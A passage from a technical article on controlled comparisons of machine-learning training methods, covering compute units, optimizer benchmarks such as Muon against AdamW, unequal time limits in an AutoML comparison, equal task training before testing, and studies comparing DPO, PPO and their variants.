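where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Other units suit other purposes.

| Unit | Suits someone who | Can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | wants a measure that doesn't depend on the machine | operations that run slowly on real hardware |
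| Tokens or examples | has limited data | extra computation per token |
| Wall-clock time | has one machine and a deadline | slow software or a busy machine |
| Generated samples | compares methods that learn from the model's own answers | long answers and the cost of grading them |
| Tuning runs | must find settings for a new task | runs of different lengths |
| Inference cost (the cost of using the finished model) | will serve many users | the cost of training |

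The formula covers only training on existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the answers it learns from. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, but can take longer because the model generates one token at a time. Two methods that train on the same number of tokens can therefore use very different amounts of compute and time.

Models that took similar amounts of computation to train can also need very different amounts to run. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B and took a similar amount of computation to pretrain. By the formula, the smaller model must have trained on about nine times as many tokens. It needs about a ninth of the computation to generate each token.

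In this invented example, methods A and B train the same model on the same data. A improves the model more per token, but it processes only 5 million tokens an hour, while B processes 10 million.

| Tokens | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 56 |
| 20 million | 66 | 62 |
| 40 million | 70 | 67 |

At equal tokens, A leads by 3 or 4 points in every row. After four hours, however, B leads by 67 to 66, having processed 40 million tokens to A's 20 million. If better software let A process 7 million tokens an hour, A would score about 67.6 after four hours and lead at equal time as well as at equal tokens.

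Whether methods are compared by steps or by time matters less when the one that needs less computation per step also needs no more steps. Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) relied on this in *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, when they tested LARS, a specialized method for training on very large batches of images. After new tuning, a simpler standard method reached the same median accuracy as LARS, 75.97%, in the same number of steps. Each of its steps needs less computation, so with equally good software it should also be at least as fast. Nado and colleagues don't claim that either method is better, because they can't show that both were tuned equally intensively.

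### Ten optimizers against AdamW

LARS is an optimizer, a rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for pretraining language models, and many papers claim that a new one reaches the same result 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025, revised October 2026) tested ten alternatives against AdamW.

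Wen and colleagues used one model design and one mixture of data, with models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on one, two, four and eight times the amount of data given by the Chinchilla ratio, a rule of thumb that about 20 training tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They tested only the most promising optimizers on the largest model, which trained on up to 193 billion tokens.

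They measured speed in tokens. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results:

*loss = a × tokens^(−b) + c*

They then used the curve to find how many tokens AdamW would need to match a rival's final loss. If the rival used 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the rival's speedup is 1.3. Some of the new optimizers do more work per step. Wen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that good software can keep this extra work below 10%, but even that could cancel nearly all of the time saved by a token speedup of 1.1.

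Tuning each optimizer separately was enough to remove much of the advantage claimed for new optimizers. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer that was twice as fast as the old recipe may therefore have been no faster than a well-tuned AdamW.

No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, such as Muon and Soap, transform whole matrices of parameters together, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. These optimizers were roughly 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. That gain did not improve benchmark scores, and with 193 billion tokens, the average on ten tests was 67.15 for AdamW and 66.98 for Muon.

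The ranking also changed with the amount of data. Muon was best at one to four times the Chinchilla ratio, and Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times.

Optimizer rankings also flipped during training. Some optimizers made rapid progress early and then leveled off. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as this happens. A model saved halfway through a long run therefore can't replace a complete run of half the length, because its learning rate has not yet come down.

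Another benchmark from 2025, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked two variants of AdamW above Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Semenov's team used batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens in its most thoroughly tuned experiments, while Wen's team used at least 400,000. Each team probably chose batch sizes that suited its hardware, so two careful studies can reach different conclusions about the best optimizer because they ran on different machines.

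### Muon at equal data and at equal time

In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two image tasks. One image dataset had the same number of images in each class, while in the other the largest class had about 100 times as many as the smallest. On every task, they tried 23 configurations of each optimizer, then trained each optimizer's best configuration with five seeds. The table compares validation loss averaged over a run, which reflects how quickly a model improves as well as its final loss.

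| Task | Equal data | Equal training time | Muon's data per hour, relative to AdamW's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 17.7 million parameters | Muon better by 3.3% | AdamW better by 7.0% | 38% |
| Language, 33.6 million parameters | Muon better by 4.5% | AdamW better by 3.4% | 47% |
| Images, equal classes | Muon better by 17.0% | Muon better by 19.7% | 34% |
| Images, unequal classes | Muon better by 22.4% | Muon better by 22.3% | 41% |

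At equal data, Muon won every comparison, including all 20 pairs of runs on the test set. But Muon took up 56% to 70% of the training time, while AdamW took up only 6% to 9%. Muon's gain per token was large enough to make up for the extra time on the image tasks but not on the language tasks.

On the first image task, Muon's lead was even larger at equal time, although its model had trained on only about a third of the data. Validation loss probably rose later in training as the model began to memorize its examples, so stopping early may have helped.

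The equal-time results on language could also slightly understate Muon's performance. Akhtar and colleagues chose its settings by performance at equal data, and tuning for performance at equal time might have led to different ones. In a single run on the larger language model, a version of Muon's calculation that needs less compute cut training time by 22% and increased the average loss by only 0.7%. That might be enough to close the 3.4% gap, but Akhtar and colleagues did not test it with more seeds.

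Matching the number of tuning runs changes the result again. A configuration picked at random from the 23 would give an average loss 13.7% worse than the best available for Muon and 7.5% worse for AdamW. The difference is larger than Muon's lead on either language task. These figures combine all the tasks, but they suggest that AdamW is the safer choice for someone who can do only one run.

Akhtar and colleagues warn against applying their time results to large models, where Muon's extra work can take up a smaller share of the total. However, *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar split in much larger models, which generate images and have 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps at all four sizes tested, and it ended with a lower loss. But in the main part of training, AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less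 time.

### A time limit that nobody enforced

Even if researchers agree on a unit, they have to check that every method kept to the limit. For example, *Winning by Peeking* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) re-examined a comparison of AutoML tools, which try many conventional models on a dataset and keep the best. The comparison was between Zhang and Zhao's own tool, Orcetra, and two established ones, FLAML and AutoGluon. Each tool had a nominal 60 seconds per dataset. Orcetra won on 57.1% of 513 datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%.

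Orcetra checked the elapsed time before starting each model but never interrupted a running model. Its median time was 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. It also chose its final model by test score, while the other two chose theirs using training data.

The comparison became less equal because four jobs ran on the machine at once, each set to use every processor core. FLAML and AutoGluon tried fewer models as a result, while Orcetra took longer. In a later run on 131 of the datasets, when the machine was even busier, Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91 because its competitors' scores got worse. Its own scores were identical on 117 of the 131 datasets.

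Zhang and Zhao then reran the comparison on 143 datasets. They stopped each search externally, gave every tool an equal share of the processor and had Orcetra choose its model using only validation data. Orcetra's win rate on those datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it no longer beat either rival significantly.

Zhang and Zhao attribute 4.8 points of the fall in Orcetra's win rate to the change in how it chose its model, and most of the rest to unequal computation. The first estimate comes from scoring the same searches both ways on 104 datasets, a difference of only five wins. The second is less certain because it is mostly what remains after subtraction. In an earlier experiment with a 30-second limit and one dataset at a time, Orcetra and FLAML took almost the same median time, and Orcetra still won on 78.4% of datasets. Unequal time therefore can't be the whole explanation, as Zhang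 and Zhao acknowledge.

Their easiest recommendation to follow is to add a column for the time each tool actually used. Readers of the original results would then have seen that Orcetra took twice its time limit.

### The same base model and data

To compare training methods, researchers should start each one from exactly the same version of the base model, whether raw or instruction-tuned.

Data is harder to match because methods use it differently. Suppose each question in a dataset has a good and a bad answer. SFT uses only the good answers, a preference method uses both, and a reinforcement learning method may use only the questions. Giving every method the whole dataset tests how well each uses it, while giving every method the same number of training tokens tests how much each learns per token. Both approaches are reasonable, but they can produce different winners, so a study should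 report which it used. It should also count extra data, such as preference comparisons used only to train a reward model.

These rules work for new experiments, but published models often start from base models that were trained differently, and retraining them all would cost far too much.

### Giving every model the same task training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose a cheaper correction, which is to give every model the same additional training for a task before testing it. They studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the scores:

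*accuracy = r + a × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new*

Here C is pretraining compute, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point below which models do no better than guessing. "New" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal compute.

The newer models led by about 7 points on the knowledge test MMLU and by 19 points on the mathematics test GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead became small and statistically insignificant.

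Equal training also reduced the progress the field seemed to have made. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score at each level of compute, once for the older models and once for all models. After the equal training, the area between the two lines shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Individual models also changed rank, by 7.7 places on average on GSM8K and by as many as 21.

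Two further experiments support the idea that the newer models had simply trained more for this kind of test. Fine-tuning only the older models gave them a similar lead over untouched copies, and equal training for both groups removed it. The newer models had no clear lead on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, but gained a large one when the researchers rewrote the questions to list all the answer options, as MMLU does. On MMLU itself, their lead disappeared when the questions no longer listed the options. The newer models were therefore mainly better at multiple-choice tests and did not necessarily know more.

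Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ran a similar experiment on many more benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They gave 61 models the same fine-tuning for each of 24 benchmarks. This training raised how often a typical pair of benchmarks ranked two models in the same order from about 76% to about 88%.

Equal task training measures how well models can do after preparation. This suits a team that plans to fine-tune a model anyway, but not someone who wants to use it as it is. It can also hide a real difference between training methods. If a method mainly helps models learn a task from very few examples, giving every model 100,000 more examples will probably erase that benefit.

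The result also depends on the training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on 500 test problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, first on only one example with a known answer and then on the benchmark's own questions, treating the model's most common answer to each question as correct.

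In published scores, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the original by about 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel's preparation, which was reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, the gap almost vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model, stayed ahead. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. But several of the fine-tuned versions had already received this kind of training, so the original may have caught up because the training works.

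### When small models mislead about large ones

Researchers usually run controlled comparisons on small models because large ones cost too much, but a method that wins with 100 million parameters may not win with 100 billion. In the optimizer study, speedups fell as models grew. Wen and colleagues extended their curves and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

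However, a method's advantage can also seem to shrink as models grow because its settings no longer suit the larger model. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derived rules for changing the learning rate and another important setting with model size. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when the settings were scaled incorrectly.

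Speedups are very sensitive to such mistakes. Loss falls slowly as computation C increases, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), so a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 0.02/0.05, or 40%, in computation. Wen and colleagues also predicted their settings for the largest model from smaller ones. They checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon's settings may have been further from optimal than AdamW's.

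*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, supports this concern. They modified Muon so that its weight matrices and updates keep a fixed size. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was still about 10% faster than AdamW, but the modified version was 20% to 30% faster. It also reached a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion parameters, though this is weaker evidence because they chose the settings by hand and report only one run of each optimizer.

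The best reply to the objection about size is to plot each method's speedup against model size instead of reporting a single result. Suppose method A has speedups of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 at 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and method B has a speedup of 1.25 at all three. A study at only the smallest size would favor A. The curves give a good reason to test B on a larger model, because A's speedup shrinks with size and is below B's at 1 billion parameters.

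Scaling curves take less compute than one might expect. A team could train models with 250 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, each at one, two and four times the Chinchilla ratio. At a given ratio, halving the model size also halves the data, so the run takes a quarter of the compute. All nine runs together take only about 2.3 times as much compute as the largest one. Every point needs a complete run, and the team should adjust the settings for model size using a rule it has checked for each method. The curves don't establish what happens beyond the largest model tested, so a claim should state the range it covers.

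### Steps for a controlled comparison

This order keeps the results from influencing choices that the team should make beforehand.

1. **Write down the claim.** Include the kinds of model and task that it covers, and choose the unit of compute that fits it.
2. **Fix the starting point.** Use the same version of the base model and the same data for every method, or state exactly what differs.
3. **Choose the sizes and budgets.** Include several of each, and decide in advance which result will count as the main one.
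4. **Tune every method separately.** Give each the same tuning budget, and choose settings by the unit from step 1. If time is what matters, the best settings at equal data may be the wrong ones.
5. **Enforce the limit from outside.** Give each run the same share of the machine, and record the time, tokens and operations it really used.
6. **Train the final models to the end.** Use several new seeds, with the same seeds and order of data for every method where possible.
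7. **Open the test set last.** Fix the models and the analysis first, then score each model once.
8. **Check for unequal preparation.** If the models had different training before the comparison, test them again after the same task training and report both results.
9. **Report curves in at least two units.** Show the variation between seeds, and if two methods change places, give the size or budget at which it happens.

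## A worked case: DPO, PPO and their variants

In 2023 and 2024, several of the strongest open chat models used DPO, while ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. Five detailed studies have since compared these methods or their variants directly. PPO beat DPO in two of them and trailed it in a third. The other two reached different conclusions about which variants of DPO are worth using. Most of the conflict comes from differences in how the researchers chose settings and what they meant by "DPO".

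### How DPO spread through open models

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three high-performing models that used DPO: Zephyr (Hugging Face), Mixtral-Instruct (Mistral AI) and Tülu 2 (Allen Institute for AI). It describes the largest Tülu 2 model as state of the art on Chatbot Arena and on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

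They attribute DPO's popularity to how easy it is to implement and use. Small teams therefore had a good reason to choose DPO even if PPO produced better models. A method that is easy to use also tends to collect more entries, which by itself raises its chance of holding the top places.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) noted that the most successful applications used PPO, yet the strong results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO. For the DPO results, they cited the original DPO paper and Mistral AI, not a count of leaderboard entries. They concluded that DPO was not superior to PPO. A year later, in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) wrote that PPO had "fallen out of favor", which they attributed to its complexity and inefficiency.

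None of these three groups argued that the high rankings of DPO models prove DPO is better. Xu and colleagues raised the idea only as a question to test. The commercial side of the contrast is no better as evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic also differed from the open developers in their base models, data and budgets.

### The DPO loss

PPO and DPO start from the same goal, which is a model that earns a high reward without moving far from a reference model. The reference is usually the SFT model from which training began. PPO tries to maximize the average of

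*reward − β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))*

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model. The setting β controls the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The ideal solution is known. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(reward/β) and rescales them to add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives

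*reward = β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt*

A reward model normally learns from preferences through the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena also uses and in which only the difference between two scores matters. DPO puts the expression above in place of the reward. The constant cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, and only the language model's own probabilities remain:

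*loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))])*

The preferred answer is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

At the start of training, the model equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The difference in square brackets is then log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 1, the loss falls to 0.22, but with β at 0.1 it falls only to 0.63. With a small β, training therefore keeps pushing the model away from the reference long after it would have almost stopped with a large β.

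DPO's loss includes only the two answers in each pair, so it doesn't directly limit other answers. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two answers half the time each and never gives the third. The data contains only a preference for the first answer over the second. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time reaches the lowest possible DPO loss, because it never gives the second. PPO can't produce this model, because its penalty for giving an answer that the reference never gives is infinite. Real language models give almost every answer some probability, so the example exaggerates the danger. It proves that DPO can favor answers nobody compared, but not that it usually does.

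### Two studies in which PPO won

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for dialogue and Code Llama models with 7 to 34 billion parameters for programming contests. On 100 dialogue prompts, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better 42 times and DPO's better 30 times, with 28 ties. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five.

The programming results were much more decisive, but they also depended heavily on how well the researchers had tuned PPO. The table shows how many introductory problems from the APPS benchmark the 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts. Each row starting with a plus sign adds one change to the row above.

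| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| PPO, first version | 18.0% |
| + rescaled training signal | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 44.4% |

Iterative DPO repeatedly generates new answers, labels them and trains on the new pairs. It would have beaten PPO easily if the researchers had stopped at their first version of PPO. They put less work into tuning DPO. They fixed the learning rate at 0.000001, searched over batch sizes and tried a few values of β on two tasks, which made little difference.

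On CodeContest, a harder benchmark, ordinary DPO solved none of the problems, while the SFT model solved 15.2% and PPO solved 22.4%. The DPO model mostly wrote meaningless code. When training destroys abilities the model already had, unsuitable settings or data are a more likely cause than a general weakness of the method. Ivison and colleagues, for example, used half the learning rate. PPO didn't always help either. On the smallest Code Llama model, it solved 29.4% of the introductory APPS problems, compared with 30.0% for SFT alone.

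Data preparation mattered as much as the algorithm. On a safety dataset, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time when it started from a general SFT model. The rate rose to 71.8% when that model was first fine-tuned on the dataset's safe answers, and to 95.8% when the researchers also removed pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. PPO reached 99.5% without either step, and its answers were more helpful.

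Ivison and colleagues ran a closer comparison, starting every run from the same 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model and using the same preference data for both methods. The table shows the average over 11 benchmarks for each of five datasets.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
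| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would still win on all five about 1 time in 16, so this is moderate evidence that PPO has a small advantage. The comparison gives only one score per method on each dataset, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

Some differences on individual skills were larger than the average difference. PPO was better at coding on every dataset, by 2.9 points on average, and better at reasoning by 1.3 points. It was worse on truthfulness by 2.5 points. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where its score was 12 points higher. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within 0.7 points of each other.

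The tuning was somewhat unequal here too. For DPO, Ivison and colleagues took settings from earlier models after checking them in pilot runs. For PPO, they explored several values of β and found that it had an important effect. They also acknowledge that PPO needs much more computation, but they did not measure how much. Someone with a fixed budget therefore can't tell from this study whether they would gain more from PPO, with its extra 0.7 points, or from, say, better data or a longer search for DPO's settings. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. A range over 14 options would be expected to be wider than a gap between two, but the choice of data clearly mattered a great deal.

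### A large search in which PPO trailed

Spangher and colleagues compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, all on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. They consulted the methods' original authors. For each algorithm they chose three settings to vary and three values for each setting, so a full search covered 27 combinations per algorithm and task. They used a larger model to judge the best version of each algorithm against the SFT model on 200 prompts. The table shows how often five of the algorithms won.

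| Algorithm | Summarizing posts | Helpful and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

REINFORCE is an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, and IPO is a variant of DPO. With 200 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so PPO's deficit of 10 or 11 points against DPO is probably real for these models, but the differences among the leaders on summarizing could easily be luck. The judge was right only about 70% of the time.

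The DPO in this study is a different method from the DPO in the two earlier ones, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Spangher and colleagues collected new preferences during training, so the model learned from its own recent answers, much as it does in PPO, whereas Ivison and colleagues used a fixed set of preference pairs.

The search also left room for improvement. The best learning rate was 0.0000001, the lowest value in the grid, in 33 of the 48 combinations of algorithm and task for which the paper lists settings. These include all three for DPO and two of the three for PPO. Lower values might have been better still, and nobody can tell from the results which algorithm would have gained most. (Some of the listed winners have a learning rate of 0.0000005, which isn't in the grid that the paper describes.)

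The search gave every algorithm the same number of settings and values, but it may have put PPO at a disadvantage by missing the settings that matter most for it. For PPO, the search varied the learning rate, the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model, and the temperature for generating answers. In earlier experiments by Xu and colleagues, PPO improved most when they rescaled the training signal and enlarged the batches, and the search varied neither.

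### What happens when every loss gets its own tuning

DPO has dozens of variants, most of which change only the loss. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight losses, including DPO's, and tuned each one separately.

Gorbatovski and colleagues had to change two of the variants, ORPO and ASFT, before comparing them with the others, because the original versions combine SFT and preference training in one stage and have no β. Moving SFT into a separate first stage raised ORPO's AlpacaEval win rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 14.8% to 24.1%, while DPO scored 23.4%. ORPO therefore went from more than 8 points behind DPO to a tie without any change to how its loss compares two answers.

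They then added a β to both losses and tuned it. In the main experiments with the same model, tuning β raised ORPO's score by another 3.46 points and ASFT's by 8.27. On a simpler summarizing task with a 3-billion-parameter model, ORPO gained 7.0 points and ASFT gained 43.4. Without tuning, ASFT would have looked far worse than the other losses on that task, but with tuning it won 87% of its comparisons, against 90% to 93% for the other seven.

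For the full comparison, the researchers tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with several learning rates. The table shows the best results for Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts.

| Loss | Type | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | pairwise | 21.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 20.9% |
| IPO | pairwise | 19.1% |
| DPO | pairwise | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 17.3% |
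| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 15.2% |
| NCA | pointwise | 15.1% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 13.5% |

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. A pointwise loss pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately, even if the gap between them is already large.

Each win rate has an error margin of 1.5 to 2 points, so none of the other pairwise losses clearly beat DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that many of the advantages claimed for DPO's variants disappear after tuning. The difference between the two types is more convincing. Only one of the 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four puts the top four in the first group. If the type made no difference, the observed division would occur with a probability of 1/70, or 0.014. With only eight losses, this test can't produce a smaller p-value.

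Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise loss on Mistral 7B. The pairwise version again did better when the researchers kept the formula for scoring an answer fixed and changed only whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise. But the results were mixed on a 3-billion-parameter model, and on mathematics the advantage was clear at 14 billion parameters but not at 7 billion. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on pairs it already ranks correctly, which would matter most on tasks of medium difficulty. This explanation fits the results but remains a hypothesis.

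Even this study didn't tune every loss equally. It tried only one learning rate for SimPO on the 8-billion-parameter model. On mathematics, it tried six values of β for DPO and eleven for SimPO, and it also tried several values of a second SimPO setting. The researchers judged each loss at its best settings, which favors lucky configurations. As a check, they averaged each loss's three best configurations on AlpacaEval, and every pairwise loss still beat every pointwise one at 8 billion parameters.

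### Twenty variants with five seeds each

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and each of 19 variants, using five seeds per method, and tested the results on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The whole project, including other experiments, took about 235 GPU-hours. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days (more than 15,000 GPU-hours) on an older type of chip.

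Li saved much of this computation by not tuning the variants individually. The paper describes the settings as each method's published defaults, but many were the same for every method, including the learning rate of 0.000001 in the main comparison. The table shows the highest and lowest scores among the 20.

| Loss | Average score | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | +4.12 | 0.013 |
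| DPOP | 53.62% | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60% | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| DPO | 49.76% | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.68% | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0026, so no variant was significantly better than DPO and only SimPO was significantly worse. The less strict Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections give the same result.

This is weaker evidence that the methods are equal than it sounds. Li's claim that five seeds give 80% power to detect a 1-point difference is far too optimistic. Scores for these variants typically vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. With that much variation, five seeds per method give 80% power only for differences of about 7 points at the corrected threshold, or about 4 points without a correction. An uncorrected 95% confidence interval for ORPO's advantage runs from about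 1.3 to 6.9 points. Because ORPO was the best of 19 variants, its true advantage is probably smaller than the observed 4.12 points, but the data don't rule out a useful gain.

Li also compares the failure to beat DPO with the earlier finding that most GAN variants did no better than the original GAN. The comparison is imperfect because Lucic and colleagues tuned every GAN variant with 100 random configurations. Li ranks the choice of loss as a minor factor, worth about 1 point, yet the average scores in this experiment span 12 points even without SimPO.

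A software fault also gave many runs the same order of training data whatever the seed, and 12 of the 20 variants finished with exactly the same loss with every seed. Models with identical training should give identical answers when they always choose the most probable next word. Yet the results vary between seeds for all 20 variants, which is hard to explain and makes the p-values difficult to trust.

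After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. Every IPO run (52.0% to 52.5%) beat every DPO run (48.2% to 49.6%). Three runs per method is a small sample, but this result hardly supports the advice that practitioners can ignore the variants and use ordinary DPO.

### SimPO's rise from last to first

Li's most surprising result is that SimPO was the worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. The settings and the way the answers were marked explain this reversal better than model size, the explanation Li gives.

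SimPO has no reference model. Its loss uses the average log-probability per token, so that long answers have no automatic disadvantage:

*loss = −log σ(β × [average for the preferred answer − average for the rejected answer] − γ)*

The setting γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should outscore the rejected one. SimPO needs a much larger β than DPO to have a similar effect, because it averages the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of adding them up, which makes the differences between answers much smaller.

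Li used a β of 0.1 for both methods and a γ of 0.5 for SimPO. The difference between the two averages would have to be 0.5/0.1, or 5, to reach the margin. The tokens of the preferred answer would have to be, on average, about 150 times as probable as those of the rejected one. No ordinary pair of answers comes close to this, so the loss pushes almost as hard on pairs the model already ranks correctly as on the others.

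According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, SimPO's developers recommend setting γ to half of β, but Li's experiments set it to five times β. Gorbatovski and colleagues also searched for the best β on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B and found that it was 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO. Li used 0.1 for both, 200 times less than the best value for SimPO. Even 20 may have been too low, since it was the highest value in the search. The data and the version of the model differed from Li's, but the gap is so large that it would be unwise to blame SimPO itself for its poor score at 1.5 billion parameters.

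The first-place result at 7 billion parameters has a different weakness. Software that scores GSM8K can mark answers strictly, accepting only a set format, or flexibly, looking for the answer elsewhere in the text.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
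| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

With flexible marking, SimPO drops from first to fourth and DPO takes the lead. Although the flexible rule is more lenient, it lowers SimPO's score, probably because it sometimes takes a later number as the answer. If each method gets the higher of its two scores, SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points, or about 11 of 1,319 problems, which is well within the noise from the choice of problems.

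Each method also had in effect only one run at 7 billion parameters, because these runs came before Li fixed the seeds. The 7-billion-parameter models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Li checked for an effect of LoRA at 3 billion parameters and found none. But before any of this training, the 3-billion-parameter model rarely used the required format, scoring 10.7% with strict marking and 62.9% with flexible marking, so its strict scores are a poor measure of mathematical ability. Li's advice to prefer SimPO for models of 7 billion parameters or more doesn't follow from these results.

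### How far DPO's settings transfer

Reusing published settings would be reasonable if the best values were roughly the same everywhere. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by training Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and β.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations differed by about 295 points on Arena's scale, so the best would win about 84% of comparisons against the worst. DPO's improvement over the SFT model was only 176 points, and the worst combinations left the model below its starting point. PPO's 42 to 30 win over DPO in the dialogue test by Xu and colleagues equals a lead of about 42 points on the same scale if ties count as half a win. The two studies used different models and judges, and no careful team would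 choose the worst settings on purpose. Still, moderately poor settings for one method could easily produce a 42-point gap.

The best settings changed with model size. Mahadik and colleagues ranked nine combinations of settings on every model, using four tests of chat quality. The two smallest models had similar rankings, as did the three largest, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. Over all 11 benchmarks, the settings chosen on the 1.7-billion-parameter model were the worst available on the 4-billion-parameter model.

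Changing the preference data could be just as harmful. The table shows the results of choosing settings on one dataset, Dolci, and using them on another, UltraFeedback.

| Model size | Transfer score (0 is best, 1 is worst) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.25 |
| 4 billion | 0.67 |
| 8 billion | 1.00 |
| 14 billion | 1.00 |

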